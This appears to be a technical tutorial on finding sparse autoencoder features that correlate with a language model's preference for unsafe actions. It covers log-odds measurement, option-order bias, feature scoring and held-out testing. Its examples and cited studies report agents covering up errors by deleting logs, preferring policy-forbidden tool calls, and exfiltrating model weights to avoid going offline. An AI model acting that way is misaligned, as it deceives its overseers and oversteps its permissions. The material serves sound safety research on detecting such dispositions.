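# Correlating sparse autoencoder features with a language model's unsafe or safe choices: selection, held-out testing and what the result shows

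## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and why it is correlated with a choice

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is one feature. AI safety researchers look for features that have high values when a model favours a harmful action and low values when it favours a harmless one.

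In an invented example, a language model works as an agent on a company's server, and one of its scripts has wiped a table of customer records. The prompt describes what happened and specifies that the system log holds the only trace of it. The model must answer with one letter, A to delete the log or B to report the error. A researcher has several hundred prompts of this sort, involving other scripts and mishaps, and wants to know which sparse autoencoder features correlate with choosing to delete the log.

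### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which computes two corrections to each vector and adds them to it. The attention part of the layer computes one using the vectors of earlier tokens, and the MLP part, a small feed-forward network, computes the other from each token's vector separately. Engineers call the running total the residual stream because layers add to it and never replace it. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, including "A" and "B".

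Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt, unlike its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activation vector x that matters most here is the residual stream at one token after one layer. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and an x with 4,096 entries. A prompt of 300 tokens therefore yields 300 × 36 = 10,800 such vectors, or about 44 million numbers.

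Those numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. If that is right, researchers need to look for directions in the 4,096-dimensional space, because no single coordinate will show a concept.

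### Encoder, decoder and training

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of candidate directions from data. Its encoder turns the activation vector into feature activations, and its decoder turns those back into an approximation of the vector. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

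Here x has n entries and f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team set M to about 65,000, sixteen times n. The i-th entry of f(x) is the activation of feature i on that token. The i-th column of the matrix W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, which the decoder multiplies by the activation and adds to the sum. McDougall and colleagues prefer to call these units "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that a model may represent in its activations. The hypothesis that latents match these concepts is disputed.

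The function σ keeps f(x) non-negative and mostly zero. Early sparse autoencoders used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps only the K largest entries, and JumpReLU zeroes every entry below a threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature.

Training pursues two aims that pull against each other: to reconstruct x faithfully, and to do so with few active features. For the JumpReLU version the loss is

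$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second counts the non-zero feature activations, and λ sets the price of each. (The ReLU version penalises the sum of the activations instead of their number.)

To see what the penalty does, take n = 2, M = 3, x = (3, 4), zero biases, and features p, q and r with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An activation of 3 on p and 4 on q rebuilds x exactly. So does an activation of 5 on r alone, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.2 for the pair and 0.1 for r. Over many tokens, training therefore favours directions that allow reconstruction with fewer active features. He and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 5 to 9 billion tokens of educational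 web text.

The reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. The three autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The features don't capture the rest, so a search through them will miss any part of the difference between deleting and reporting that lies there.

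### Names come afterwards

The loss does not refer to deleting logs or to any other concept. A trained feature has only an index and a direction, and people name it later, after reading the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues, for example, named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its top-ranking passages all mention the bridge. Nobody does this by hand for tens of thousands of features. The usual method, which *Qwen-Scope* describes, is to collect the passages that strongly activate a feature and have a stronger language model write a short description of what they share.

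Such a name is a guess about when the feature is active, and it may be a poor guide to what the model will do. In the log example, a feature labeled "deleting files" may well be active on every prompt, because every prompt offers deletion as an option. It would then be equally active whether the model chose A or B. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about the deception features they found, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Researchers cannot identify the features that go with the choice from names alone, so they need to measure the choice and compare it with the features' activity.

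### Correlation as a search tool

The measurement is a number for each prompt, the action log odds, which is positive when the model prefers the unsafe action. The comparison is a correlation across prompts. The Pearson correlation between feature i and the log odds y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations,

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

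and it runs from −1 to 1, reaching the ends only when the points lie exactly on a falling or a rising line. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the two numbers always rise together, on a straight line or not. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 1, 2 and 10 on four prompts whose log odds are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The order agrees perfectly and Spearman gives 1, whereas Pearson gives 0.88, because the jump to 10 bends the line.

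A correlation takes into account how strongly the model prefers the unsafe or safe choice. One common alternative, which *Qwen-Scope* describes for steering, sorts examples into those that show a property and those that do not, then compares average activations. This discards the degree of preference. Prompts with log odds of 0.2 and 4 go into the same "unsafe" group, although the model is nearly undecided on the first. Correlation also requires little computation or memory. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) used a running tally to compute Pearson correlations for over 400,000 features of the small model Gemma-2 2B, without needing gradients or stored activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe covariation with behaviour as the typical way researchers discover features.

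### The procedure in five steps

1. Measure the choice. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records the action log odds at the point where the answer begins.

2. Record the features. At a chosen layer, the encoder converts the activation vector of each prompt into feature activations. The researcher has to decide which token to read. The last token before the answer is one natural place, and *Qwen-Scope* reads the last token when it compares benchmarks. Cho and colleagues read the tokens that the model generates, and where an answer runs over several of them they take each feature's maximum.

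3. Score the features on discovery data. Each feature gets a selection score, such as its correlation with the log odds, and the researcher ranks the features by it.

4. Fix the selection. Before looking at any other data, the researcher writes down which features to test, which sign each correlation should have, and how large it must be to count.

5. Test on held-out data. The researcher computes the correlations of the selected features again, on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. A correlation that keeps its sign and passes the threshold is a retained correlation.

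Most entries in the table from step 2 are zero. With 400 prompts, one token per prompt, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features of which 50 are active at a time, the table has about 26 million entries. Only 20,000 of them can be non-zero, which is less than one for every three features. Most features are therefore zero on all 400 prompts, and their correlation is undefined because the variance in the denominator is zero. Many others are active on only one or two prompts. A feature that happens to be active on a single prompt with extreme log odds can rank high by luck, which is the most obvious reason for step 5. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. For claims that a feature predicts an outcome, they count a correlation on the training data as weak evidence and successful prediction on held-out data, against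 a relevant baseline, as moderate evidence.

Published studies follow this outline with other measures of behaviour. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) divides the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into discovery and validation halves of about 7,021 each. It scores features with Mann–Whitney tests, which compare ranks between two groups, and leaves out the middle 50% of questions to separate the groups clearly. *NExT-Guard* (2026) looks for features of unsafe content. It scores each feature by the difference between its mean activation on unsafe and on safe texts, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations, and uses the Pearson correlation as a second check. However, its labels describe the text, and a model can process dangerous content and still choose the safe action. Cho and colleagues correlate features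 with the outcome of the model's own answer, which is closer to the log example.

### Where the method comes from, and what is public in 2026

Sparse autoencoders are based on dictionary learning, a method older than language models that describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In 2023 several groups applied it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Anthropic's team began with a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues extended the method to a production model in May 2024. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported a search for features that started from the model's output. Given a prompt and some "positive" and "negative" next tokens, the search used gradients to rank features by their estimated relevance to the difference between the two groups of tokens. It quickly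 found features for profanity and other unsafe content in an autoencoder of 131,072 features for the small model GPT-2.

Training autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers depend on public sets. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers all layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and selected layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* for the Gemma 3 family on 19 December 2025. The table compares it with two sets for Alibaba's Qwen models. The set from He and colleagues was announced in June 2026, with the weights promised for "the coming months".

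| Language models | Base or instruction-tuned | Where the autoencoders read | Features per autoencoder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | both | attention output, MLP output and residual stream, every layer | 16k to 1m | McDougall and colleagues |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | base, except Qwen3.5-27B | residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | instruction-tuned | the same three sites as for Gemma 3 (for 8B, only the residual stream of layers 0–8) | 16K or 65K | He and colleagues |

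Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes autoencoders for larger open models. Neuronpedia (2026), an open platform for browsing features, also lists autoencoders for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss.

The second column of the table matters because an agent that answers "A" or "B" is normally an instruction-tuned model, and its activations differ somewhat from those of the base model. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. To account for this difference, McDougall and colleagues continue training each base autoencoder on chats with the instruction-tuned model. Cho and colleagues applied the Gemma 2 autoencoders to an instruction-tuned model without retraining, relying on earlier reports that the reconstruction error stays low. The error may be low on chats but high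 on long agent prompts full of file paths and log lines. The researcher can easily check this by comparing x with its reconstruction on the study's own prompts before computing any correlation.

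## Measuring the preference for an unsafe action as log odds

In the log example, where "A" deletes the log and "B" reports the error, the action log odds for one prompt are

$$L = \log p(\text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{safe})$$

where p(unsafe) is the probability of "A" as the next token, p(safe) is the probability of "B", and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.12 and "B" a probability of 0.48, then L = log(0.12/0.48) = log 0.25 = −1.39. The sign is negative because the model favours reporting, and the size corresponds to odds of four to one.

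### Reading the number from two logits

For every token v in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw score z_v, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p(v) = z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for "A" and "B" and cancels in the subtraction:

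$$L = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) call this difference the "logit margin" in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They turn it back into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which gives the unsafe answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. Here σ(−1.39) = 0.2, the same as 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48).

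The other 0.40 of the probability lies on tokens such as "I" or "Neither", and L does not depend on it. If the two letters had probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0048, L would still be −1.39, although the model would almost never answer with either one. The sum of the two probabilities is therefore worth recording next to L. Jaipersaud and Creager end each forced-choice prompt with "Answer with a single letter." and the prefix "Final answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token.

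### Longer actions, and more than two of them

Agents mostly act through tool calls, which contain many tokens. The log probability of a sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a long call tends to score lower than a short one regardless of what it does. Suppose the call that deletes the log has three tokens and a total of −0.9, while the call that reports the error has six tokens and a total of −1.5. The difference of the totals is +0.6, which favours deleting. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives −0.30 and −0.25, and the difference becomes −0.05, which favours reporting. The difference of the totals is the log odds of producing one exact string rather than the other. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but the averages are no longer the log probabilities of the calls.

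Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, use the averages and allow for several alternatives. Their candidate-action margin for a target action a_t is

$$m_A(x) = \ell(a_t \mid x) - \log \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{alt}}} \exp \ell(a \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, ℓ is the length-normalised log probability, and the sum runs over the alternatives. The second term, known as log-sum-exp, pools the alternatives into one. With ordinary probabilities the pooling is exact: if two safe answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18, the term is log 0.48, and L is −1.39 as before.

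With length-normalised scores, the exponentials can add up to more than 1, and the margin depends heavily on the number of alternatives. Suppose the example had a third tool that asks an administrator and scores −0.45. The second term would become log(e^(−0.25) + e^(−0.45)) = 0.35, and the margin would fall from −0.05 to −0.65, although the preference between deleting and reporting is unchanged. If some prompts offer two tools and others five, any feature that responds to the length of the tool list will correlate with the margin. The simplest way to prevent this is to offer the same number of alternatives on every prompt.

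### What a continuous target gains

A yes/no label records only the sign of L, which can be the same on every prompt. Chen and colleagues tested three models in a simulated workspace where a policy forbids one of the available tool calls, although the call would work. Gemma3-27B preferred the forbidden call in all 60 held-out scenarios, so a yes/no label would have been constant and no feature could have correlated with it. The size of L can still vary from prompt to prompt.

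Log odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01, but their log odds are 4.6 and 6.9. This is useful because many of a model's probabilities can be near these extremes. Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve an assigned goal. The probability of the harmful choice was near 0 in 62 of them and near 1 in 135.

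In separate prompts, the researchers had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then predicted the log odds, L, as a constant plus a multiple of importance minus a multiple of severity. This formula explained 56% of the variance in L on conflicts left out of the fit. Much of the variation in L therefore follows how important the model ranks the goal and how severe it ranks the harm.

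One pass through the model gives the log odds L with no sampling error. If the model chooses the unsafe action 20% of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten sampled answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The drawback of L is that it can vary widely where behaviour hardly changes. At −9 the unsafe answer has odds of about 1 in 8,000, and at −12 about 1 in 160,000. Pearson correlation gives that gap the same weight as the gap between −1.5 and 1.5, where the unsafe share rises from 18% to 82%. Spearman correlation reduces the influence of extreme values, but it still depends on the ranking of prompts on which the model would almost never misbehave.

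### Letters, order and wording

Language models often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, so part of L may have nothing to do with deleting or reporting. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates selection bias from order sensitivity. Selection bias is a preference for certain letters that shows up in pooled answers, while order sensitivity is a change in the answer to a single question when its options are reordered.

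A small pooled letter bias is only weak evidence that a model's choices don't depend on option order. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the spread of the letter rates exactly equals the flip rate (the share of questions whose chosen option changes across orders) times the skew of the letters among those questions. If 40% of the questions flip, and the model always picks "A" on half of them and always picks "B" on the other half, the pooled letter rates are exactly even, so flips have to be counted question by question.

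Let s be the preference that comes from what the options say and b the pull of the letter "A". Then L = s + b when the unsafe action is under "A", and L = s − b when it is under "B". If L is 0.9 in the first case and −2.1 in the second, then s = −0.6 and b = 1.5. A researcher who always put deletion under "A" would conclude that the model leans towards deleting, even though its preference based on content is against it.

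This error may not affect the correlation, because adding the same b to every prompt leaves a correlation unchanged. Shuffling the letters randomly for each prompt, and testing each prompt in only one order, can distort the correlation more. It turns a constant offset into variation of ±b, and a feature that responds to which option comes first will then correlate with L. A fixed order can also distort the correlation, because b can differ between prompts.

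The remedy is to counterbalance within each prompt by asking the question in both orders and averaging the two values of L, which gives s. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* describes an equivalent rule, which picks the option whose probabilities in the two orders have the larger product. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, this is also the option that the averaged L favours. Each order is a separate pass through the model, so the feature activations need to be averaged over the same two passes.

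Some corrections need less computation because they estimate the letter preference once and divide it out. *SCOPE* (2025) cites a method that makes this estimate from only 5% of the data. If the unsafe action always has the same letter, however, the correction subtracts the same number from every log odds value and cannot affect a correlation. Averaging does not always remove every flip either. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a study of tasks with 20 options in which dividing out the letter preference and averaging over all rotations of the list reduced the flip rate from 0.33 to below 0.2. According to the literature that *GYROval* (2026) reviews, telling the model that the order is random does not eliminate the bias.

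Wording can change L more than the answer letters do. Jaipersaud and Creager average L for each conflict over ten prompts (five phrasings of the question, each in both orders). When they embedded 94 of the conflicts in a fictional workplace scenario, L fell by roughly 7.5, enough to turn odds of 40 to 1 for the harmful choice into odds of about 45 to 1 against it. Tool names can also affect the choice. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents choose a forbidden tool. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had names such as `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`, and 59.3% when they had names such as `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tools' functions and the warnings about their consequences stayed the same. Using neutral names, or several names for each tool, keeps such effects from being mistaken for a preference about the action.

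### From a letter to an action

Even a well-balanced L measures only a preference between two answers, while the concern is what an agent will do. Jaipersaud and Creager tested the connection between preference and action with a two-stage protocol. In the choice stage, the model answers the forced-choice question with one letter. In the action stage, it receives two tools with neutral names, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it, and a reminder that it may reconsider. It must then make a single tool call.

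The researchers sampled the letter in some runs and inserted it themselves in others, once with the harmful letter and once with the refusing one. Insertion allowed them to estimate what follows a choice that the model would rarely make. Let q₁ be the probability of a harmful call after the harmful letter, and q₀ the probability of one after the refusing letter. The overall probability of a harmful call is then

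$$P(\text{harm}) = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\sigma(L/\tau)$$

where τ is the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens the model's distribution when it is below 1. Across the 252 conflicts, q₁ was 0.981 and q₀ was 0.034. At the study's temperature of 0.7, an L of −1.39 gives σ(−1.98) = 0.12, and the predicted rate of harmful calls is 0.034 + 0.947 × 0.12 = 0.15. Letting q₀ and q₁ vary with the conflict barely improved the predictions on held-out conflicts, so nearly all the differences between conflicts came from L.

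This is good evidence that the letter means something to the model, but the test is easy to pass. The letter is already in the transcript when the model acts, and the model followed it even when the researchers had inserted one it would rarely have picked. The high q₁ may therefore measure consistency with an earlier answer more than a disposition to act.

The same study also tested the model in formats that did not use answer letters. On the 94 conflicts with a fictional scenario, the model chose a letter in one version, described its next action in a sentence in another, and made a tool call in a third. In three other versions, it worked through a simulated mailbox over several turns. A second language model judged whether each response carried out the harm, refused it, or did neither, for example by escalating to someone else.

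| How the model responds | Harmful, % of all responses | Harmful or refusing, % of all responses | Harmful, % of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 37.5 | 100 (by construction) | 37.5 |
| One sentence | 47.8 | 91.7 | 52.1 |
| One tool call | 73.8 | 86.9 | 84.9 |
| Mailbox, facts and harmful action stated | 45.3 | 76.8 | 59.0 |
| Mailbox, only the facts stated | 25.4 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| Mailbox, facts to be found by reading | 2.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 |

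The first percentage in each row is the product of the other two. The forced choice underestimates harmful tool calls by half and overestimates harm more than tenfold in the last mailbox, where the model never reached a decision in most runs. The mailbox figures also contain some error. One of the researchers labelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 25, but on only 6 of 10 in the version that states only the facts.

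The formats gave very different results for one conflict, in which the goal is to avoid ten minutes offline and the harm is sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. Within the fictional scenario, the harmful letter in the forced-choice question had a probability below 0.001 in all ten prompts, yet the model chose to send the weights in all ten sampled sentences and all ten sampled tool calls. The wording is a likely reason. The forced-choice question describes the act as a transfer to an unauthorised party, while the other two formats leave the model to connect the restriction with sending a file to a review panel. The effect of tool names in *PropensityBench* is consistent with this explanation, although neither study isolates it.

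A search by correlation depends more on the order of the prompts than on the level of L. Adding the fictional scenario preserved the order fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between the log odds with and without it. Both sets of log odds come from forced choices, however, so they do not show that L correctly ranks prompts by the risk of a harmful tool call. Researchers interested in tool calls do better to score the calls themselves, as Chen and colleagues do, and to check the scores by sampling real calls on some of the prompts. Even this score covers only part of the behaviour, because many different strings can carry out the same action.

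Agents also get more than one chance to act. In *PropensityBench*, every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent receives increasingly urgent messages to finish its task until it uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. An agent with a 5% chance of choosing the harmful tool at each of twelve independent turns would use it in 46% of runs. The log odds at the first turn would be −2.9, which understates the risk over the whole run.

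### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models reason at length before choosing, so L depends on where in the reasoning the researcher reads it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, preferred each move as it reasoned. The model had to move through a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning at up to 80 points, typically 20 tokens apart, and appended a fixed text that forced an immediate answer. They then read the logits of "LEFT", "RIGHT", "UP" and "DOWN", for a total of 98,310 forced-action readings.

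Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the action that the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, close to the 0.25 of a random guess. The average rose to 0.92 over the last quarter, and at the last reading the forced action matched the action taken in every decision. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. It still changed later after 8.9% of readings above 0.9.

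The earliest readings also reflected a bias towards certain words. Before any reasoning, the eventual action had an average probability of 0.66 when it was "RIGHT" but only 0.14 when it was "UP". Log odds from the bare prompt would therefore be a poor target for a reasoning model, and it is much better to measure them at the end of the reasoning.

When L is read late in the reasoning, the text already written determines much of the decision. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt of one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The forced answer gave the action from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that belonged to the prompt. A feature that correlates with L at this point may therefore respond only to conclusions the model has already written down. The model may not simply be repeating a named action,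 though, because the probability rose in almost the same way in readings taken before the reasoning first proposed any action.

### Knowing better and acting anyway

Asking the model whether an action is acceptable and using the log odds of that verdict is simpler, but it may not measure the model's preference for taking the action, because a model may not act on what it believes. Okcu and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch. They trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from activations, to estimate where the model "believed" it was in the grid, and they inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move under that belief. For example, if the model believes there is a 0.8 probability that it is in a position where moving up is worth 2, and moving up is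 worth nothing elsewhere, then moving up has an expected value of 1.6. A model that instead moves left, for a certain value of 1, has a gap of 0.6.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes' estimates of the position became less certain. The inferred values are rough, since they predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after it, so the size of the fall deserves little weight. In three decisions where gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall, it correctly answered in separate queries that the way was blocked, and this observation doesn't depend on the inferred values.

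Chen and colleagues found the same split for safety, on a larger scale. They presented each scenario once as a choice between tool calls and once as a judgment question, and scored the judgment as log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK). Of the 60 held-out scenarios in which policy forbade the call, Qwen3-32B judged the call correctly but still preferred to make it in 16, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60. A probe trained on the judgment prompts could still recover the judgment from the activations on the action prompts. Using the ALLOW/BLOCK log odds as the target of a feature search would therefore select for features of the verdict, which in Gemma's case was correct even though the model preferred the forbidden call every time.

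## Scoring and selecting features on discovery data

To compare features with the action log odds L, the researcher needs one number per feature for each prompt, but the autoencoder computes an activation for every feature on every token, at every layer it covers. The researcher has to decide how to reduce these activations before computing any score, and these decisions determine which features can score well.

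### Choices before any score exists

The choice of layer affects which concepts the features can represent. *NExT-Guard* compared layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B and of a safety classifier built on it, using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught. F1 was roughly 20 points higher on average at layer 18 than at layer 9, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern for a model's own answers. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, the best feature's correlation with answering correctly was 0.13 in layer 1 of Gemma-2 2B, 0.55 in layer 17 and 0.39 in layer 25. Searching every layer avoids having to guess which one to use, but it multiplies the number of candidate features, and so the number that correlate by chance.

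The last token before the answer is the natural place to read feature activations, but at a middle layer some relevant information may still be on earlier tokens because later attention layers haven't moved it yet. The last token is also often formatting, such as the colon in "Final answer:". *NExT-Guard* ignores formatting tokens, partly because special tokens often have unusually large activations and autoencoders mostly train on plain text. A researcher who reads the last token can't ignore it, so they should check the reconstruction error there in particular.

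Features can also be scored on tokens that the model generates, which Cho and colleagues prefer because they reflect output more than input. But the generated text may already contain the outcome. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where the good outcome is a refusal, the best feature in each of 25 layers had a correlation between 0.69 and 0.78. The automatic descriptions of these features include "negative sentiments or refusals" and first-person pronouns, which fits replies that begin "I cannot", but also semicolons and food. A refusal changes most of the text, so many features can correlate with it without having influenced the decision.

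When the researcher reads a feature's activations on several tokens, pooling reduces them to one number. Suppose one feature has an activation of 6 on a single token of a 300-token prompt and 0 elsewhere, while another has 0.1 on every token. Averaging gives the first feature 0.02 and the second 0.1, so the weak, constant feature ranks higher. Taking the maximum gives them 6 and 0.1, so the brief, strong one ranks higher. Reading only the last token gives 0 for the first feature unless it fires there.

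A feature's maximum activation tends to be higher in longer texts because they give it more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens is active somewhere in 39% of 50-token prompts and in 95% of 300-token prompts. If the longer prompts have lower log odds, many unrelated features will correlate negatively with L. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and number of tokens. They report that if they pooled all the prompts of a task, differences between these groups would typically account for most of a probe coefficient.

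The last choice is an activity filter, the minimum number of prompts on which a feature must fire. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes only features with a root-mean-square activation below 10⁻⁸, which in practice means the silent ones. A simple case shows what a stricter filter would remove. If a feature has the same activation on m of n prompts and is zero on the rest, its correlation with L is

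$$r = \bar{z}\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}$$

where z̄ is the average log odds of the m active prompts, in standard deviations above the mean of all prompts. A feature that fires on one extreme prompt (z̄ = 3) gets r = 0.15 if there are 400 prompts and r = 0.48 if there are 40. Small discovery sets therefore need the filter most.

A strict filter can also remove the features the researcher wants to find. If the model would delete the log on only ten of 400 prompts, a feature that fires on exactly those ten is an excellent candidate, but a filter that requires features to fire on at least 20 prompts would remove it. The filter uses only activations, not L, so it can't favour features that match L by luck.

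### The common scores

The Pearson and Spearman correlations use L itself. Several other scores first split the prompts into an unsafe group U, where L is positive, and a safe group S, where it is negative. The simplest is the difference of class means,

$$d_i = \mu_{U,i} - \mu_{S,i}$$

where μ is the feature's mean activation in each group. *SAFER* (2025), which studies the reward models that grade a language model's responses during training, ranks features by the absolute difference between chosen and rejected responses. It then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each top feature is to safety and keeps those with the highest rating. The weakness of d is that it depends on scale, so features with large activations tend to rank high.

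The variance-normalised difference in *NExT-Guard* corrects for this:

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_{U,i} - \mu_{S,i}}{\sigma_{U,i} + \sigma_{S,i}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation within each group. Suppose two features are silent on every safe prompt. On four unsafe prompts, one has activations 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the other has 0, 0, 0 and 12. The class means favour the second feature, 3 to 2.5. The normalised scores are 5 for the first and 0.58 for the second, because the second owes everything to one prompt.

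Rank tests such as Mann–Whitney discard the size of activations altogether. The statistic counts pairs made of one unsafe and one safe prompt:

$$U_i = \#\{f_i(u) > f_i(s)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{f_i(u) = f_i(s)\}$$

The Mann-Whitney U statistic divided by the number of pairs is 0.5 for a feature that does not separate the groups and 1 for one that separates them completely. Sparse features produce so many ties at zero that this value stays close to 0.5. A feature that fires on 10% of unsafe prompts and never on a safe one gets only 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. With 200 prompts in each group, an unrelated feature would still be very unlikely to score this high, so the test's p-value is more informative than the score.

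A sparse probe scores all features together. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* fits one to harmful and harmless prompts by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_k(w\cdot\tilde a_k+b)}\right)+\lambda\left[0.9\,\lVert w\rVert_1+\frac{0.1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here y_k is +1 or −1 for the two kinds of prompt, ã_k holds the activations divided by each feature's root mean square, w holds the weights and b is a constant. The first penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and a feature's score is the size of its weight. To predict L instead of a label, a researcher would replace the logarithmic term with the squared prediction error.

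Probe weights and correlations can rank features differently. If two nearly identical features both correlate with L, the probe may put almost all the weight on one of them. A feature uncorrelated with L can also get a large weight. Suppose one feature responds to both an intention to delete and prompt length, and another responds only to length. If length is unrelated to L, the second feature has a correlation of zero, but subtracting it makes the first a better predictor. The researcher also has to choose λ, usually on validation prompts, which then count as discovery data.

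The scores that treat one feature at a time are closely related. Guo and colleagues point out that for a single feature, the correlation determines a linear probe's coefficient up to rescaling, and so does the difference in class means when the target has two values. The rescaling varies from feature to feature, so the rankings can still differ, though in practice they may not differ much. *NExT-Guard* reports highly consistent rankings from its own score, the Pearson correlation, F1 and mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. Cho and colleagues steered a model with features chosen by correlation and by mutual information, and it scored 55.5% and 55.0% respectively on the MMLU exam, a gap smaller than the spread between their runs. The choice of layer and token position seems to matter more, at least when the two groups are as distinct as safe and unsafe texts.

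### A correlation that depends on two prompts

Suppose a feature has activations (0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 0) on six prompts whose log odds are (−2, −1, −1.5, 1, 2, 0.5). The means are 0.83 and −0.17. The products of the deviations from the means add up to 8.83, the squared deviations of the activations also add up to 8.83, and those of the log odds to 12.33. Therefore

$$r = \frac{8.83}{\sqrt{8.83\times 12.33}} \approx 0.85$$

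This apparently strong correlation depends entirely on the fourth and fifth prompts, the only two where the feature is active. Dropping the fifth lowers r to 0.69, and dropping both leaves the correlation undefined because the feature is zero on the other four. The log odds on those four prompts range from −2 to 0.5, and the feature doesn't explain any of that variation.

Switching to another score doesn't solve the problem, since the Spearman correlation is also 0.85 and the Mann–Whitney share is fairly high at 0.83. A feature that fires on two of the six prompts at random has a 1 in 15 chance of hitting the two with the highest log odds, so among 3,000 such features about 200 would. Because the researcher keeps the highest scores, the selected correlations will be too high on average and need testing on held-out data. Reporting the number of active prompts next to each correlation also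 helps.

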